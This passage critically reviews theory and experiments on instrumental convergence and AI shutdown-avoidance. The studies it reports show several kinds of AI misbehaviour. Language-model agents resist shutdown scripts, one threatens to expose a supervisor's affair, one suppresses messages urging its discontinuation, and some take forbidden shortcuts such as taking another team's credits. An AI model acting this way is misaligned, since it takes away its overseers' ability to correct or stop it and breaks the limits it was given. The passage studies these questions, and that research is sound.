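Krakovna and Kramar then imagine an agent in a state that it never visited in training, and from which it can't get back to any state that it did visit. One action shuts the agent down, and the others lead to further new states. The shutdown state gives its reward once, but the agent can return to some of the other states again and again. They prove that the agent will probably avoid shutdown:

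1. Take a state that the agent can revisit, and let $V$ be the number of visits it can make, with later visits discounted. If the agent is patient enough, $V$ is greater than 1.
2. Suppose shutdown is best for some goal. Its reward must then be higher than the reward of the revisitable state, since otherwise the agent would do better by going there $V$ times.
3. Swap the two rewards. The agent can now collect the higher reward $V$ times instead of once, so shutdown is no longer best.
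4. The swap changes only the rewards of states that the agent never saw in training, so the new goal fits the training as well as the old one did.

If there are $n$ such states, each goal that favours shutdown has $n$ different partners that don't. Leaving ties aside, at least $n/(n+1)$ of the goals therefore favour avoiding shutdown. With nine states, this is 90 per cent.

How patient the agent must be depends on the state. For a state it can reach after two steps and then revisit every second step, $V$ is $\gamma/(1-\gamma^2)$, which exceeds 1 when $\gamma$ is above about 0.62. More patient agents can use more distant states, so $n$ increases with $\gamma$.

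Krakovna and Kramar also assume that rewards are never negative, which strongly affects how many agents choose to shut down. Suppose the agent can shut down and receive a reward once, or stay for ever in B, C or D and receive that state's reward at every step. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, staying is worth ten times as much as receiving the same reward once. If the four rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, only about one agent in 4,000 shuts down. If they are uniform between −1 and 0, about 86 per cent do, because shutting down ends the negative rewards. If the shutdown state gave its reward at every step, like A in the earlier version of the example, a quarter of agents would choose it in both cases.

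The last step of the proof also requires that the agent had no route to the new states during training, at least if we judge actions in training by their long-term reward. Krakovna and Kramar don't list this assumption. For example, suppose the agent gets 1 at every step of its training task, but could leave for the new situation and get 5 once, for shutting down. With $\gamma = 0.9$, staying is worth 10 and leaving about 5, so the agent stays. If we swap the rewards so that it can get 5 at every step in the new situation, leaving is worth more than 40. An agent with that goal would have left during training, so the goal doesn't fit its training.

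In this theorem, "most goals" means most of the goals that fit the training, and Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent is equally likely to learn any of them. Counting only these goals is better than counting all possible ones, because it excludes those that would have made the agent behave differently in training. But the assumption still treats unseen states as if the agent had learned nothing about them. When the coin was in a new place, the CoinRun agent behaved much as it had before, not as if it had assigned random values to the new levels. A system that had learned to stop on request in thousands of situations might likewise stop in the next one, although many other goals would fit its training equally well.

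Generalisation could also make power-seeking more likely. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that training would reinforce goals that motivate power-seeking. A highly capable system with such goals would behave well while it expected supervisors to penalise bad behaviour, and so it would earn high rewards. If that is right, these goals are more common among trained systems than a uniform draw would suggest. Both possibilities concern how training selects among goals that fit the same behaviour, so a uniform draw is a guess about that selection rather than a neutral starting point. Krakovna and Kramar call it a simplifying assumption and would like others to investigate how likely it is to hold.

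### What an experiment has to do

Researchers can test for convergence by checking whether an AI agent seeks more access to a computer system than anyone has asked it to get. They should give the agent many different final goals, such as sorting photographs, translating letters and planning a holiday, and keep the tools, files and rules the same. At some point the agent should have a chance to get access that would widen its later options, without being told to take it or rewarded for doing so. In control runs, the same access should be available but useless.

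Each part of the design rules out a different explanation. The agent is given several goals because behaviour seen with only one may be specific to that goal. The surroundings stay the same because, if they changed along with the goal, either could explain the behaviour. The prompt doesn't encourage seeking access, since an agent that sought it for that reason would just be obeying the prompt. The control, in which access is useless, is needed because agents also take access out of habit or by mistake. If they take useful access in 60 per cent of runs and useless access in 55 per cent, its usefulness explains only 5 of the 60 percentage points.

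Even this design would test only part of the thesis. Giving a language model a goal in a prompt shows how it pursues an assigned task, but not which goals it acquired in training. The researchers would also have to choose the list of goals, and therefore how much weight each kind of goal gets.

Researchers should also choose the control before they adjust the experiment to produce results. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which researchers threaten a model with replacement, see no misbehaviour, and keep changing the scenario until some appears. They then remove the threat, and the misbehaviour becomes less frequent. But they had selected a scenario that happened to produce a lot of misbehaviour with the threat, so almost any change would probably have reduced it.

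A single incident cannot establish a claim about many goals, because it doesn't show what agents with other goals would have done in the same situation. This applies to the July 2026 breach of the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI agents, which the evaluation organisation METR examined.

### Three experiments on language models

Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, tested 16 versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, saved at different points in its training, on InstrumentalEval, a set of 76 written scenarios about behaviours such as evading shutdown, copying oneself and deceiving people. GPT-4o scored each response for signs of instrumental reasoning.

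The model showed signs of instrumental reasoning in 25.0 per cent of the 76 scenarios after learning to imitate example answers, and in 38.2 per cent after training on pairs of better and worse answers. It then began reinforcement learning, with rewards for answers that a program could check, as in mathematics and coding. The figure reached 46.1 per cent early in this stage and fell to 11.8 per cent by the end. Thirteen scenarios produced instrumental reasoning only in the first version of the model, and three only in the last.

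This is some evidence against the view that reinforcement learning steadily increases instrumental behaviour. The exact figures are uncertain, partly because a second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on only 55 per cent of responses at the peak, though on 88 per cent at the end. The researchers also cut off every response at 1,024 tokens (fragments of words). If later versions of the model reasoned at greater length, they may not have reached an answer before the cutoff, which could have lowered their scores.

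The experiment has a more basic problem as a test of convergence, which is that it varies the model's training and not its final goal. It also has no control scenarios in which the same behaviour would be useless. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) uses the same 76 scenarios but adds a sentence or two to the prompt that encourages or forbids instrumental behaviour. This can show how well a model follows such instructions, but not whether it would choose the behaviour without them.

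Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, come closer to the right design. They gave ten models seven tasks in simulated workplaces, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. In one task, a team's cloud service is about to run out of credits, and the agent can take some from another team without the finance department's approval. The prompt didn't mention the shortcut. Each model did each task three times under each of eight conditions, and agents took the shortcut in 86 of the 1,680 runs (5.1 per cent). The table shows the four conditions that matter most here.

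| Shortcut | Official route | Runs in which the agent took the shortcut (out of 210) |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden, useful | open | 4 |
| Forbidden, useful | blocked | 37 |
| Permitted, useful | open | 17 |
| Permitted, useless | open | 1 |

The last two rows are the control, and they suggest that models take a shortcut partly because it is useful. But the rules allowed the shortcuts in both rows, so there was nothing wrong with using them, and the experiment has no such control for forbidden shortcuts. Blocking the official route made rule-breaking much more common, whereas telling the agent that success was critical made no difference. When GLM-5.1 was still 500 credits short, it took them from the other team, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortage and left the task unfinished.

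The seven tasks still don't vary the final goal independently of the situation, because each has its own workplace and shortcut. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues acknowledge that such evidence doesn't by itself establish convergence across final goals. Many of the shortcuts also complete the present task instead of improving the agent's position for later choices. For example, submitting a job from somebody else's account helps the agent reach C but doesn't keep B, C and D open. Leaving hidden notes for future sessions, the shortcut in another task, is closer to what the thesis describes.

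The models also differed greatly. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 accounted for none. All ten models had the same tasks and incentives, so the differences must come from the models themselves, probably in large part from their training.

Järviniemi and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute ran the largest of the three experiments, collecting 628,653 samples from 23 models in 11 simulated environments. In one environment, an assistant decides which workplace messages the chief executive should see and can suppress a message that recommends discontinuing the assistant. The researchers independently varied 12 features of each environment, including whether the model had a stated goal, whether that goal conflicted with what people wanted, and whether misbehaving would achieve anything.

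Stating a goal and creating a conflict were among the features with the largest effects. Of the cases where either had a clear effect in a particular model and environment, 92 per cent showed an increase in misbehaviour. But whether the misbehaviour would work made little difference. Järviniemi and colleagues take this as some evidence that the models weren't strongly driven by consequences and responded more to prominent features of the story. They add that the clues about whether an action would work were often subtle, while the conflicts and threats sometimes took up several paragraphs.

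This seems to disagree with the control in *Instrumental Choices*. Järviniemi and colleagues measure effects by odds, since a rise from 1 to 5 per cent is a much bigger change than one from 50 to 54. By that measure, making a permitted shortcut useful multiplied the odds of taking it by about 18, although this figure depends on a single case in the control. The results may differ because agents in *Instrumental Choices* could try the tools and see what happened, so they had better evidence about which actions would work.

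Järviniemi and colleagues vary whether the model has a stated goal, but they don't compare many goals in the same environment. A large effect can also be hard to interpret. In one environment, recent Claude models almost never misbehaved unless goals conflicted. When the researchers read the transcripts, they found that the "misbehaviour" often meant asking the user for clarification before sending an urgent email, which may just have been sensible caution. They conclude that their work gives no direct evidence for or against instrumental convergence, because they have no explicit model of what the systems believe or what outcomes they are trying to bring about.

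### The evidence on shutdown

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) asks whether experiments support the more alarming claim that it is difficult to design competent agents that will shut down on request when they would otherwise cause an existential catastrophe. He examines what he considers the most comprehensive study of resistance to shutdown, by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues.

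Researchers gave 13 models a series of mathematics problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. An instruction to allow the shutdown reduced this to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. When the researchers said that shutdown took priority over every other instruction, Grok 4 still resisted in 2 per cent of runs.

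Thorstad gives four reasons why these results don't support the alarming claim:

- Nothing in the experiment would have caused a catastrophe, or even significant harm.
- It is a single study of a single task.
- Most of the resistance that remained after clear instructions came from one model.
- Still clearer instructions removed it. Researchers at Google DeepMind told three leading models exactly how to let the shutdown happen, and all three complied. They also complied when the researchers told them that the purpose was to wipe them out and replace them with a more capable system.

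Defenders can reply that nobody could responsibly run the experiment with a real catastrophe at stake, so low-stakes tests are the only kind available. But Thorstad can answer that an agent that ignores an interruption during a mathematics exercise may behave very differently when it has evidence that people would die as a result.

Other experiments weaken the objection about a single study. Thorstad mentions one in which Claude 4 read fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair, then threatened to reveal the affair. *Instrumental Choices* also includes tasks in which agents can tamper with shutdown controls. But more studies don't necessarily make the interpretation clearer. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), the supposed instinct depended heavily on the prompt's wording. GPT-4o attacked another agent for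 its energy in 83.3 per cent of trials, but in only 16.7 per cent when the prompt called the simulation a game.

One model that resisted shutdown would be enough to cause harm if many people used it, so the third reason doesn't show that shutdown is safe, but it does count against the claim that capable agents *in general* resist. The fourth reason suggests that the models hadn't understood which instruction took priority and were mostly trying to finish the task. This is the best explanation of these results, since a model that wanted to survive should have resisted more, not less, when told it would be wiped out. However, users won't always give such careful instructions, and Thorstad agrees that people should make shutdown requests clear, especially when the stakes are high.

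Schlatter and colleagues varied the instructions about shutdown but kept the task the same. Their experiment is therefore even weaker evidence about convergence than about safety. To test whether self-preservation is convergent, researchers would have to give the models other goals and compare how they respond to shutdowns that would prevent them from achieving those goals and to shutdowns that would not.
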